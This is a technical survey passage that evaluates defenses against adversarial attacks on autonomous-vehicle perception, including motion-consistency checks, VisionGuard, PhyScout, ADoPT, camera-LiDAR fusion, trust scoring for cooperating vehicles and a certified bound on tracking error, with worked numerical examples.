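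Jitter can also have causes other than an attack, such as missed detections. Pedestrians and cyclists move more erratically than buses, and Liu and colleagues found that benign and attacked energies overlap more for these road users. A single threshold is therefore less reliable for the people most at risk from a wrong label.

An attacker can also try to remove the jitter. Liu and colleagues tested three adaptive attacks on nuScenes, giving the attacker full knowledge of the detector and TAME but no control over the tracker:

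| Attack | Attacks detected | Labels corrected | False alarm rate per benign sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware RP2 | 93.5% | 92.1% | 4.1% |
| Smooths the boxes' motion | 80.5% | 78.6% | 11.8% |
| Suppresses the jitter set | 78.4% | 72.5% | 12.1% |
| Lowers the energy directly | 76.1% | 72.4% | 12.5% |

Under the last attack, 27.6% of the labels remained uncorrected. The paper reports a false negative rate of only 16.9% for that attack, although it defines this rate as the share still misclassified after the defense.

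Liu and colleagues argue that the attacker faces a dilemma, since smoothing the motion weakens the attack on the detector. That is plausible, but they don't report how often the adaptive patches changed the detector's label, so readers can't calculate how many attempts succeeded overall.

In the plotted adaptive example, the energy moves back and forth across the threshold. TAME decides frame by frame, so the final label could alternate between "pedestrian" and "car". Unstable labels are dangerous even without an attacker. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) investigates a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian. According to passages of the report quoted by Streetsblog (2019), the system sensed her nearly six seconds before impact, but then changed her classification several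 times and could not predict her path correctly.

### What happens when motion is wrong

When appearance and motion conflict, TAME always uses the class indicated by motion, on the assumption that motion is harder to forge. The energy is symmetric, so it can't show which of the two was forged. Suppose a pedestrian is correctly labelled from appearance, but an attacker has falsified the boxes so that the motion classifier favours "car". With the probabilities from the earlier example, the energy is again 2.90, and TAME replaces the correct label with "car". A defense that only raises an alarm would leave the correct label in place. Liu and colleagues did not test this attack, and they excluded attackers who control the tracker.

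False motion can look smooth. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, designed a fixed camouflage for a vehicle's body that shifts its estimated 3D box as the viewing angle changes. In their best result across different scenes, the average shifts in three successive frames were 0.18, 0.37 and 0.70 m. If these frames were half a second apart, as nuScenes's annotated frames are, TAME's formulas would give a false speed of about 0.7 m/s and a false acceleration of about 0.6 m/s², both ordinary for a car changing lanes.

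This attack was also simulated, and it worked poorly on detectors it had not been optimized for, shifting the box by at most 0.13 m. Ju and colleagues aimed to cause braking and did not test labels. Their method also keeps the box's dimensions close to the true ones, so TAME's motion classifier would probably still choose the right class. But the result weakens the assumption that an attacker cannot produce smooth false motion. Wang and colleagues showed that an attacker can also choose a real path that misleads a tracker.

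PhySense is less exposed because motion is only one of its four kinds of evidence. Even without behavior, it corrected 83.3% of labels. But false behavior could do more harm than missing behavior, and an attacker who distorts the 3D box may also change the size estimate.

Real objects can also move unusually. A worker riding on the rear step of a refuse lorry looks like a pedestrian but moves like a lorry. The dimensions of the bounding box might keep the label correct, but if they don't, TAME would relabel an exposed person as a truck.

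Learned expectations about motion have failed on real roads. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) describes a tow truck pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle through Phoenix. Waymo's software mispredicted the pickup's path, though the label was not at fault. Two Waymo cars hit the pickup within minutes of each other, at low relative speeds and without injuries. TAME might not detect anything odd about such a pickup, because its nine numbers don't include the direction an object faces.

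Automatic correction can do more harm than good when attacks are rare. On nuScenes, PhySense corrected 98.3% of falsified labels but assigned a different label to 5.1% of objects that were already labeled correctly. If attackers falsified 10 labels out of 10,000, always using PhySense's label would fix about 10 and spoil about 510. At these rates, correction increases the number of correct labels only if attackers falsify more than about 5% of them. Many of the spoiled labels would be harmless swaps between cars and trucks, the classes PhySense most often confuses. Yu and colleagues present PhySense's label as a suggestion, so the planning software can take both possibilities into account, whereas TAME's rule outputs only one.

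## VisionGuard and PhyScout, which look for hidden and invented objects

If an attacker hides a stop sign from the detector, PhySense and TAME have no label to correct. VOGUES can detect a hidden person or vehicle from parts such as limbs or wheels, which a stop sign lacks. Two defenses from the same 2024 security conference use other evidence. VisionGuard monitors how the ego vehicle moves. PhyScout tracks small visual details on an object, which remain in the image even if the detector stops reporting the object.

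### Why physical attacks flicker

A printed patch tends to work in some frames and fail in others, because its apparent size, angle and background change as the car approaches. *VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed other researchers' published videos of their attacks and concluded that none stayed effective throughout, though its table gives no timings for several of the attacks. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers, also describes steady attacks on moving vehicles as hard but possible.

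Attackers try to make patches robust by optimizing them over many random sizes and angles. Han and colleagues drove towards a stop sign from 50 m away and measured its size in 1,470 frames. Small sizes were far more common than large ones, whereas attackers usually sample all sizes equally. This helps explain why existing patches flicker, but an attacker could fix this mismatch by sampling sizes in the proportions that a real camera records.

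Han and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the chance that a patch works in every frame, and conclude that over 70 frames this chance is extremely small. Their formula doesn't support that conclusion, because it gives a limit of about 84% for an attack that works on 90% of frames, with images 416 pixels wide and a sign that is 20 pixels wide when first seen. The chance would be 0.06% if the frames were independent, but neighbouring frames look almost the same. The videos are therefore better evidence for flicker than the formula.

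### How VisionGuard turns flicker into an alarm

Suppose a car brakes whenever it detects a stop sign and speeds up again whenever the sign disappears. VisionGuard detects the resulting jerky motion without looking at the camera image:

1. A Kalman filter combines satellite positioning with an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, to estimate the car's position, heading and speed.
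2. A time-series model called ARIMA predicts the same quantities from their recent history.
3. VisionGuard computes two residuals, which are the differences between the estimated state and a short-term and a long-term prediction. If both exceed their thresholds, it enters a warning state.
4. During the warning, it adds up both residuals in every frame. If the total passes a third threshold, it raises an alarm and the car makes a safe stop. Otherwise the warning expires and the total returns to zero.

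In its basic form, the ARIMA prediction is

ŝₜ = μ + Σ φᵢsₜ₋ᵢ + Σ θᵢeₜ₋ᵢ

where s stands for earlier states, e for earlier prediction errors, and μ, φ and θ for constants learned from normal driving. The short-term prediction uses five states spread over the last 25 frames to predict the next one. The long-term prediction uses the last five frames to predict the next five, so it increasingly depends on its own earlier predictions.

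The table shows a simplified case at ten frames per second. The car travels at 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² when it detects the sign and accelerates at 2 m/s² when it loses it. Both predictions are made by extending the speed's latest rate of change, instead of using ARIMA. The short-term prediction is for one frame ahead and the long-term one is for two. The thresholds are 0.2 and 0.4 for the residuals and 8 for the total, as in one of Han and colleagues' simulations.

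| Frame | Sign detected | Speed (m/s) | Short-term residual | Long-term residual | Total | Total if the sign never flickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Yes | 9.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | No | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | No | 9.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | Yes | 8.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| 6 | Yes | 8.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
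| 7 | No | 8.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

Both cases start a warning in frame 1, because sudden braking is unexpected whether or not there is an attack. With a steady sign, the car keeps braking as predicted and the total stops at 2. With a flickering sign, every switch adds to the total, and the alarm comes in frame 7. Real brakes respond more gradually, so a real alarm would take longer.

In this example, three switches between braking and accelerating trigger an alarm, but one hard stop does not. The warning lasts 50 frames, or five seconds. A car following a hesitant driver could switch that often without any attack. Han and colleagues trained ARIMA on 100 simulated drives with gradual acceleration, steady speeds, turns and smooth braking, so the training data included no emergency driving.

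### Detection in simulation and on a campus road

Han and colleagues tested VisionGuard in two driving simulators, LGSVL and Carla. They ran each attack ten times in clear weather, and VisionGuard detected all of them. The table shows typical times from the start of a run.

| Attack | Effect | Warning (s) | Alarm (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAP | Hides a stop sign | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| ShapeShifter | Hides a stop sign | 2.5 | 5.0 |
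| Adv-MSF | Hides a bench from camera and LiDAR | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Nested-AE | Invents a stop sign | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| RP2 | Relabels a stop sign | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| AdvCam | Relabels a stop sign | 4.5 | 5.0 |

VisionGuard also detected every attack when the lighting, weather, road surface, starting speed or surroundings changed. In a comparison on the same kind of video, PercepGuard detected all of the ShapeShifter attacks but none of the SLAP attacks, as expected of a defense that needs a label to check.

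The computation takes one to three milliseconds per frame, but gathering the evidence takes much longer. The alarm came 0.5 to 3 seconds after the warning. A car at 40 mph travels 54 m in three seconds.

In the road tests, a small ground vehicle drove at 5 m/s towards printed stop signs ten metres away. Over 30 runs, VisionGuard detected every attack that hid a sign. With an ordinary sign, its false alarm rate per run was zero when the sign was on the left of the road and 3.3% when it was on the right. In the published example, the alarm came after 1.3 seconds. If the vehicle had kept its speed, it would by then have been about 3.3 m from the sign. That distance is enough to stop from 5 m/s, but not from normal driving speeds.

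Another 15 drives included one or two pedestrians, and VisionGuard again detected every attack. Because all of these drives contained an attack, they don't show how often VisionGuard raises false alarms when pedestrians make a car brake and set off again.

Repeating the simulations would be difficult. According to the *VisionGuard* code release, the LGSVL simulator is no longer maintained and nobody can add new adversarial objects to its maps. The release does include the sensor data that Han and colleagues saved.

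### False alarms and unsettled thresholds

VisionGuard cannot distinguish attacks from other causes of unsteady perception. In simulation, heavy rain and dense fog made detections flicker and caused false alarms. One of 30 road videos without attacks also produced a false alarm, when a very bumpy road blurred the image. An alarm overrides later driving commands and stops the car, which may be dangerous on a fast road in heavy rain.

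The perfect detection rates are also hard to reconcile with another test by Han and colleagues, who varied one threshold at a time over 20 benign and 20 attacked runs and measured how well VisionGuard separated the two groups. It scored between 0.85 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect separation. A detector with such a score that catches every attack must also raise false alarms in at least 5% to 15% of benign runs. In a further test, the best settings caught all 20 attacks with no false alarms in 20 benign runs, but with so few runs, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

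The right threshold for the accumulated total is unclear too. The simulations used 8 or 10. The road test raised alarms at a total of 7.1, so it must have used a lower threshold, which the paper doesn't give. Han and colleagues' search for the best value gave about 0.7. Unless the units differ, that threshold would have caused false alarms in the benign road runs, which had totals of 1.5 and 2.7. Han and colleagues may be right that the thresholds need little adjustment between types of attack, but these figures suggest that each new vehicle would need its own tuning.

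### Attacks that do not flicker

Han and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack. They argue that nobody knows how to make a physical attack that works consistently, and they varied VisionGuard's thresholds only against existing attacks. They also excluded patterns that change over time, such as those shown on a screen, and attackers who falsify the positioning or inertial sensors. They acknowledge that an attacker with a projector who knows how long a warning lasts could wait for it to end and attack again.

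VisionGuard cannot detect a steady attack, so it works worst against the most reliable attacks. If the stop sign in the example were hidden in every frame, the car would continue past it at 10 m/s, both residuals would stay at zero, and VisionGuard would raise no alarm. An invented object that appears and stays in place would cause one firm stop, which looks like ordinary braking.

Such attacks already exist. The fixed camouflage by Ju and colleagues produces a smoothly growing position error that makes simulated planning software brake hard, though they did not test it against VisionGuard. Xie and colleagues did test their umbrella attack against VisionGuard in a simulated drone test, and it raised no alarm at any threshold they tried.

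The tracker can also hide flicker from VisionGuard. Zhang and colleagues point out that tracking can make an intermittent error continuous, because a confirmed track survives missed detections. If a false car appears in two frames out of three, the tracker may fill the gaps and the ego vehicle may brake smoothly. VisionGuard's simulations fed perception results to the simulator's controls, and Han and colleagues do not describe a tracker that would have filled such gaps. A vehicle with a good tracker might therefore give VisionGuard less evidence than those experiments did.

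### How PhyScout follows points on an object

PhyScout looks for evidence before the car reacts. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *PhyScout*, proposed checking sensor data for consistency over space and time to detect false inputs. Xu, Deng and Zhang, in *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*, extended the approach from cars to other robots. Visual odometry estimates a camera's movement by following fixed details from one image to the next. Their extended version uses the same details to check objects:

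1. It finds *feature points*, such as corners, whose brightness differs sharply from their surroundings. For each object, it keeps the points inside the detected box.
2. It compares two successive frames to work out where those points are in three dimensions.
3. It uses the relative movement of the object and the ego vehicle to predict where the points will appear in the next image.
4. It matches each predicted point to the nearest real one and computes the average error.

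A low error means the object's surface is still where it should be. If its box has disappeared, the system reports a hidden object. If the box remains but its label has changed, the system reports a misclassification.

For example, suppose one corner of a parked car is 20 m ahead and 2 m to the right of the camera's line of sight. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the corner appears 1,000 × 2/20 = 100 pixels to the right of the image centre. After the ego vehicle moves forward by 1 m, the corner should appear at 1,000 × 2/19, or about 105 pixels. If the camera finds a corner there but the detector no longer reports a car, something is wrong with the detector. A patch stuck to the car doesn't prevent this check, because the patch also has corners that move with the car.

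### PhyScout's successor in tests

Xu and colleagues tested the extended version with the Apollo driving software in the Carla simulator. They edited the data inside Apollo, for example by removing a car's box or changing its label to "bird". They also falsified the ego vehicle's position and movement, which the system checks using points from the whole image. The system detected 99.5% of the attacks when there was no fog. Detection took 64 ms for hidden objects and 66 ms for changed labels, far less time than VisionGuard needs.

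These attacks were an easy case because they left the camera image untouched, so every feature point was genuine. Xu and colleagues also put patches on a door and a stop sign and drove a small ground vehicle towards them. The errors followed the same pattern as in simulation, but the paper gives only example plots, not detection rates.

In fog, the system detected no attacks because the detector's boxes flickered and the camera images had too few usable points. On simulated highways, fast driving left fewer stable points and caused false alarms in the check of the ego vehicle's position. Xu and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate.

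Objects also disappear when there is no attack. When a pedestrian walks behind a van, the pedestrian's box disappears and corners on the van replace those on the pedestrian. The system matches each predicted point to the nearest real one, so the error could stay low and cause a false alarm. The paper describes no test of this situation, which is common on busy streets.

The published rules also need a correct box to start from. They can detect a car that disappears or changes its label, but not one that the attacker has hidden or mislabelled since it came into view. For those cars, a separate measurement such as a LiDAR return would be more useful. Xu and colleagues mention invented objects but give no rule for detecting them and did not test any.

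They did not test an adaptive attack either. They argue that one would be difficult because the attacker would have to manipulate most of the feature points, which are spread across the object. But the rule for hidden objects raises an alarm only when the error is low, so an attacker could avoid the alarm by increasing the error, which may be easier. A screen with a moving pattern on the back of a car would create corners that don't move with the car. If the detector then lost the car, the system might treat it as really gone.

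## Camera and LiDAR fusion as a cross-check

When an attacker has hidden a car ever since it came into view, a second sensor can supply the evidence that PhyScout's successor lacks. LiDAR times the return of laser pulses, which gives an object's position in three dimensions whether or not the camera's detector recognizes it. To fool a vehicle with both sensors, an attacker has to hide a pedestrian from both or make both detect a nonexistent one at the same place and time.

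Driving systems already combine, or *fuse*, camera and LiDAR data, mainly for accuracy. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers also came to regard fusion as a general defense, assuming that at least one sensor stays unattacked. Three attacks have tested that assumption.

### Averaging and comparing

Suppose the car ahead is 30 m away. The camera estimates this correctly, with a standard deviation of 2 m, because distance is hard to judge from a single image. An attacker makes the LiDAR report 40 m, and the system assumes its usual standard deviation of 0.5 m. The standard average weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

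fused distance = (30/2² + 40/0.5²) / (1/2² + 1/0.5²) = 39.4 m

The average is close to the false value because the falsified sensor is normally the more accurate one. The standard deviation of the average is 0.49 m, the same as if the sensors had agreed, because it is calculated only from their two variances. The planning software therefore receives a wrong distance with high confidence and no sign that the sensors disagreed.

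A comparison tests the difference, as a gate tests an innovation:

D² = (40 − 30)² / (2² + 0.5²) = 23.5

Without an attack, D² in one dimension exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time, so this raises an alarm. A false distance up to 5.3 m from the camera's estimate would still pass, because the camera measures distance imprecisely. The test is much stricter sideways, where the limit is 0.7 m if both sensors are accurate to 0.2 m.

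Some fusion designs don't produce separate camera and LiDAR estimates to compare. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes three designs. One runs a detector on each sensor and merges the results in the tracker. Another uses the camera's box to choose which LiDAR points to search. The third mixes both sensors' features inside one neural network, which outputs a single set of boxes, so a designer who wants a comparison would have to add a separate detector for at least one sensor.

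Fusion can stop crude attacks even without an explicit comparison. Hallyburton and colleagues simulated *LiDAR spoofing*, in which a laser adds false points to the scan, and placed the points at locations unrelated to the camera image. The attack generally produced a false object in under 5% of attempts against three of the four fusion algorithms. The fourth was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

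### One object hidden from both sensors

Cao and colleagues attacked the fusion software in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, assuming an attacker with complete knowledge of the software. They hid an object from both sensors by changing its shape, which alters the camera image and the LiDAR scan. For everyday objects, they computed shapes that the software would not detect, such as a traffic cone that looks slightly worn.

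| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Three types of object, each in 100 recorded driving scenes | Over 91% of attacks succeeded |
| The same objects against a different fusion algorithm | About 75% succeeded on average |
| Printed object and a real LiDAR on a vehicle | No detection in 107 of 108 frames |
| Miniature scene with a real camera and LiDAR | 85–90% success at 20 positions |
| Apollo in a simulator, 100 runs | A collision every time, and none with an ordinary cone |

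Comparing the sensors cannot expose this attack, because both show an empty road. The evidence is weaker for real roads than for simulated ones, because the real-vehicle test covered only the LiDAR and the test of both sensors used a miniature scene.

A radar might still detect the object, but Cao and colleagues doubt that emergency braking based on radar or ultrasound would reliably prevent the crash. They cite a study in which such systems failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time. VisionGuard detected an attack of this kind in simulation, but only because the hidden object flickered in and out of view.

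### False LiDAR points in line with a real car

The attack by Hallyburton and colleagues exploits the camera's weakness at judging distance. A box in the image could belong to an object anywhere inside a *frustum*, the pyramid of space that widens from the camera through the box. If an attacker adds LiDAR points inside the frustum, behind or in front of a real car, the points seem consistent with the camera's box.

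In one example, 20 false points placed 7 m behind a car made a fusion algorithm report the car at the false position, although the real car had 238 points. Hallyburton and colleagues simulated over 75 million attacks on seven algorithms, four of which used both camera and LiDAR, and all seven were vulnerable. For almost every car 15 to 40 m away, some combination of distance and number of false points produced a false object. This result assumes the attacker finds the best combination for each car, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

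An older defense, CARLO, looks for laser pulses that seem to pass through a detected object. It missed 92% to 100% of these attacks, depending on the algorithm.

They also tested a Kalman-filter tracker with a 99% chi-square gate, using about 60 false points per scan:

- At an intersection, the attacker placed ten false clusters over two seconds, each closer to the ego vehicle than the last. The detector reported eight of them and the gate accepted all eight. The resulting track appeared to be about one second from a collision.
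- On a highway, five clusters over one second moved an existing track gradually away from the car ahead. That car seemed to be accelerating, although it was keeping pace with the ego vehicle, so an adaptive cruise control would have sped up towards it.

The highway case is the slow drift that a gate cannot stop, except that a second sensor now appears to support it. A separate distance estimate from the camera would limit the drift. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 m tall at 30 m produces a box 50 pixels tall. If the LiDAR puts the car at 40 m, the same box implies a height of 2 m, which is unusual for a car. If the LiDAR puts it at 33 m, the implied height is 1.65 m, which is normal enough that the check would miss the shift.

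In a physical test with a LiDAR, the attackers could move the false points nearer or further away at will. The LiDAR and the laser were both stationary, however, and keeping a laser aimed at a moving vehicle is much harder. Apollo braked unnecessarily for the false points, but only in a simulation based on recorded data.

### A sensor that delivers old data

Two sensors can also disagree because data from one of them is late. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) presents DejaVu, an attack that changes the apparent recording times of images and scans but not their contents.

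Cameras and LiDARs record at different rates, so the fusion software pairs each image with the scan that has the nearest timestamp, provided the gap is below a tolerance. Suppose a scan recorded at 0.5 s carries the timestamp 0.6 s. The software pairs it with the image recorded at 0.6 s and computes a gap of zero, but a car crossing at 15 m/s has moved 1.5 m in the 0.1 s between the scan and the image.

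The table gives scores for cars, out of 100. MVXNet and BEVFusion are detectors and MMF-JDT is a tracker. The tracking scores come from an earlier version of Shahriar and colleagues' paper, which gives them in full.

| Delay | MVXNet | BEVFusion | MMF-JDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 88.8 | 82.1 |
| Camera, 1 frame | 84.1 | 82.2 | 72.4 |
| LiDAR, 1 frame | 9.7 | 30.5 | 80.9 |
| Both, 1 frame | 9.7 | 9.6 | 81.9 |
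| Camera, 3 frames | 84.0 | 82.2 | 22.1 |
| LiDAR, 3 frames | 1.9 | 30.5 | 81.3 |
| Both, 3 frames | 1.9 | 9.6 | 81.3 |

One frame of LiDAR delay cut MVXNet's accuracy by 88.5%. The model still detected many of the cars but placed their boxes where the cars used to be, and a detection counts only if its box sufficiently overlaps the true one. Three frames of camera delay cut the tracking score by 73% and raised identity switches from 10 to 78.

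BEVFusion scores equally badly with a LiDAR delay of one frame or three, although objects move further in three. The tracking score hardly changes when both sensors are equally late, even though every object's position is then out of date. The score seems to measure agreement between the two streams more than the current accuracy of the tracks. A lag common to both sensors could therefore be more dangerous than this table suggests.

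In an Autoware simulation, replayed LiDAR scans made the ego vehicle fail to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another run, the vehicle braked for a car that had already passed. The attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network. Shahriar and colleagues did not try the attack on a real vehicle.

Every check based on motion depends on accurate timestamps, because speed is distance divided by time. If two scans recorded 0.1 s apart have timestamps 0.2 s apart, every object seems to move at half its real speed, and an impossible movement may look plausible.

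Shahriar and colleagues suggest cryptographically signed timestamps, sequence numbers and several independent clocks. Signatures alone would not be enough. On a test network, the attackers took over the master clock that all the sensors followed, so a sensor would have signed the wrong time.

They also built a detector that converts images and scans to a common form, measures how similar each of the last three images is to each of the last three scans, and learns which patterns of similarity are normal. Its separation score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.97 and 0.99 on two datasets when the delay was constant, but 0.92 and 0.88 when the delay was random. At 0.88, catching every attack would cause false alarms on at least 12% of benign inputs, or more than one a second at ten inputs per second.

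### ADoPT and the history of LiDAR points

A LiDAR scan can also be checked against earlier scans, without using the camera. A real car was normally in the previous scan too, slightly further along its path, while a cluster that a laser has just added was not. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) introduced such a check, called 3D-TC2, which predicts how objects should move and compares this with the detected boxes. Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, work with the points themselves, because detectors often draw poor boxes around small or distant objects. Their system has four steps:

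1. It keeps the last ten scans, which cover about a second.
2. It estimates how each point moved from one scan to the next, by minimizing (mismatch between the scans) + 2 × (differences in movement within a cluster). The second term stops false points from pulling real ones towards them.
3. It moves the old points to where they should be now and merges them with the new scan.
4. It groups nearby points into clusters and discards every cluster that contains an old point. Whatever remains has no history, and if enough remains, ADoPT raises an alarm.

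Cho and colleagues tested this on nuScenes with simulated false objects. Dense attacks used up to 200 points and sparse ones up to 64. The table gives attack detection rates and false alarm rates per scan. 3D-TC2 appears twice because its results depend on the detector.

| | Dense car | Dense cyclist | Dense pedestrian | False alarms, dense setting | Sparse car | False alarms, sparse setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
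| CARLO | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% | 47.2% | 54.4% | 47.9% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% | 20.7% | 53.5% | 16.6% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% | 19.6% | 84.2% | 16.3% |
| ADoPT | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% | 4.5% | 85.4% | 9.3% |

ADoPT is clearly better than the older checks, especially for pedestrians. But at ten scans per second, even a 4.5% false alarm rate means a false alarm about every two seconds. The researchers also tuned the clustering separately for each attack, requiring at least 17 points for dense attacks and 9 for sparse ones. On the road, the type of attack isn't known in advance, and running both settings together would give a false alarm rate between 9.3% and 13.8% per scan.

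A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van has no history either. Cho and colleagues use the ten earlier scans to separate real arrivals from false ones, which helps if the pedestrian was visible in the last second. If not, the minimum cluster size probably helps. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s emerges 15 cm further with each scan, so the first scan may contain too few points to raise an alarm, and those points then serve as history for the next scan. A fast car emerges more abruptly. The researchers list occlusion as a cause of false alarms but don't report a separate rate for new arrivals.

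By the same reasoning, an attacker might evade the check by growing a false object a few points at a time. They did not test this, as their attacks lasted a single scan. A false object that survives its first scan has a history in the second. They propose deleting suspicious points immediately so that the points never become part of that history, but this works only if ADoPT detects the object as soon as it appears.

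Most of the false objects that ADoPT missed were touching real ones, so their points merged into one cluster. Cho and colleagues consider these misses harmless, since the car has to avoid the real object anyway. The highway attack by Hallyburton and colleagues makes that doubtful, because it starts at a real car and then moves the false points away from it.

ADoPT takes 2.1 seconds per scan, during which a car at 40 mph travels 38 m. A coarser version takes 0.7 seconds but keeps only about 87% of the detection accuracy.

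### Trust in sensors and cooperating vehicles

An alarm raised when two sensors disagree does not show which one is wrong. One approach is to record how reliable each source has been. Recent work on this mostly concerns vehicles and roadside sensors that share their detections, which provides more than two sources to compare.

*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) gives every source and every track a trust value between 0 and 1. Trust in a track rises when a source reports it and falls when a source that should have seen the object does not. A source gains trust by reporting trusted tracks and loses it by missing them. To avoid penalizing a source whose view is blocked, MATE works out from the LiDAR points which areas each source can see.

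The system then multiplies the Kalman gain by the source's trust, raised to an adjustable power. In the earlier hijacking example, an innovation of 20 pixels with a gain of 0.5 moved the track by 10 pixels. If the source had a trust of 0.2 and the power were 1, the track would move by only 2 pixels. In simulated intersections, MATE removed 94% of the tracking error caused by attacks and identified compromised sources with nearly 90% accuracy.

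MATE has difficulty with an attacker who falsifies one object and reports the rest correctly. Suppose a vehicle reports 20 objects per frame, one of them false, for ten frames. If trust is roughly the share of correct reports, with the count starting at one correct and one false report, the vehicle's trust is 191/202, or 0.95. More frames would not lower it, because 19 of every 20 reports would still be correct. Trust calculated separately for the false object would be 1/12, or 0.08.

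*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, which keeps separate records by vehicle and object. SABER first runs a cumulative sum (CUSUM) on each vehicle's omissions and unsupported reports about each object. When the total passes a threshold, SABER opens a record for that vehicle and object and compares the vehicle's reports with those of the other vehicles. The vehicle's lowest-scoring record then limits overall trust in it.

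They tested both systems on a simulated dataset with three to five cooperating vehicles, with attacks that lasted ten frames and targeted one object. These results are for vehicles that share detected boxes:

| Attack | System | Attackers flagged | Honest vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides an object | MATE | 97.2% | 14.5% |
| Hides an object | SABER | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| Invents an object | MATE | 11.4% | 10.1% |
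| Invents an object | SABER | 100% | 5.6% |

MATE flagged vehicles that invented an object barely more often than it flagged honest ones. It caught more of the vehicles that hid an object, but raised four times as many false alarms. A stricter version of MATE detected more of the invented objects, 36%, but also flagged 32% of honest vehicles.

SABER excludes a vehicle's own reports from the evidence used to judge it. When Liu and colleagues removed this rule but kept the same threshold, detection of invented objects fell from 100% to zero, because the attacker's reports supported each other. The researchers acknowledge that attacks of one or two frames may end before SABER reacts, and that an attacker can spread the evidence across targets by switching between them. If only one honest vehicle can see the object, SABER may also be unable to determine whether that vehicle or the attacker is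 wrong.

### When redundancy holds

A car with one camera and one LiDAR has no third sensor to settle a disagreement between them. If its planner treats an object as real when either sensor reports it, an attacker must fool both to hide a pedestrian, but a few false LiDAR points can make the car brake. Requiring both sensors to agree makes it harder to invent an object but easier to hide one. Missing a pedestrian is usually worse than braking for nothing, so in a city it is better to accept a report from either sensor. On a highway, where sudden braking is dangerous, a milder response such as slowing down and leaving more space seems better.

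When the camera and LiDAR disagree, a third sensor can indicate which one is wrong. In the example at the start of this section, suppose a radar reports 30.5 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. D² is 0.06 between radar and camera but 180 between radar and LiDAR, so the LiDAR is probably wrong. Formal guarantees for such rules hold only if fewer than half of the sensors are compromised.

The comparison is valid only if the measurements describe the same moment, so the clocks need protection as much as the sensors do. The sensors must also fail for different reasons. PercepGuard lost much of its advantage when attackers falsified the speed reading along with the image, which required a separate attack on each sensor. The cone designed by Cao and colleagues fools the camera and the LiDAR at once, so in a majority vote those two would overrule a radar that had detected it correctly.

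## Certified bounds on tracking error

An attack detection rate measures performance only on the attacks that researchers tried. A *certificate*, or certified bound, is a proved limit on error that holds for every attack in a stated class, including untested ones. For a classifier, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) defines this as a guarantee that the prediction stays constant within some set around the input. A certificate for a tracker might guarantee that the track stays within 1 m of the object as long as the attacker controls at most one sensor.

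A *conformal interval* also comes with a proof, but its guarantee is statistical. A designer measures the tracker's error on, say, 99 calibration examples with known positions and takes the 95th smallest error as a radius. A circle of that radius around the track contains the true position in at least 95% of new cases, if those cases are drawn in the same way as the calibration examples. An attacker who chooses the case breaks this condition. The theorem borrowed for VOGUES has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the models make errors independently even under attack.

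### A bound from the gate

The association gate already provides a certificate. Take the filter from the lane example, with ten frames per second, a position gain of 0.5 and a velocity gain of 0.1, and a gate of radius r around each prediction. After n attacked frames,

shift ≤ 0.5rn + 0.1rn(n − 1)/2

To prove this, write yₖ for the innovation in frame k. It moves the position estimate by 0.5yₖ immediately. It also changes the velocity estimate by 0.1yₖ, which moves the position again in each of the n − k frames that remain. Adding up all the contributions gives

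shift = Σ (0.5 + 0.1(n − k)) yₖ

Every weight in this sum is positive, and the gate limits each yₖ to at most r. The attacker therefore gets the largest shift by setting every innovation to r in the same direction, which gives the bound. A frame where the attacker only hides the object counts as yₖ = 0. The argument also works in two dimensions, because a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths.

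With r = 1.5 m, the bound is 2.7 m after three frames and 14.25 m after ten. It exceeds the width of a typical lane after four frames, so it soon stops being useful.

The proof assumes that the gate and the gains are fixed, that the filter starts with the correct position and velocity, and that the object moves at exactly constant velocity. A chi-square gate widens when the attacker hides the object, which allows a larger shift. If the object brakes at 8 m/s², it is 4 m from its predicted constant-velocity position after one second, so the ten-frame bound rises to 18.25 m.

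The error can also keep growing after the attack. Three frames of attack at the edge of the gate leave the track with a false velocity of 4.5 m/s, and the next prediction is 3.15 m from the object, so the gate rejects the real detection. If the track then coasts for two seconds, the error reaches 11.7 m.

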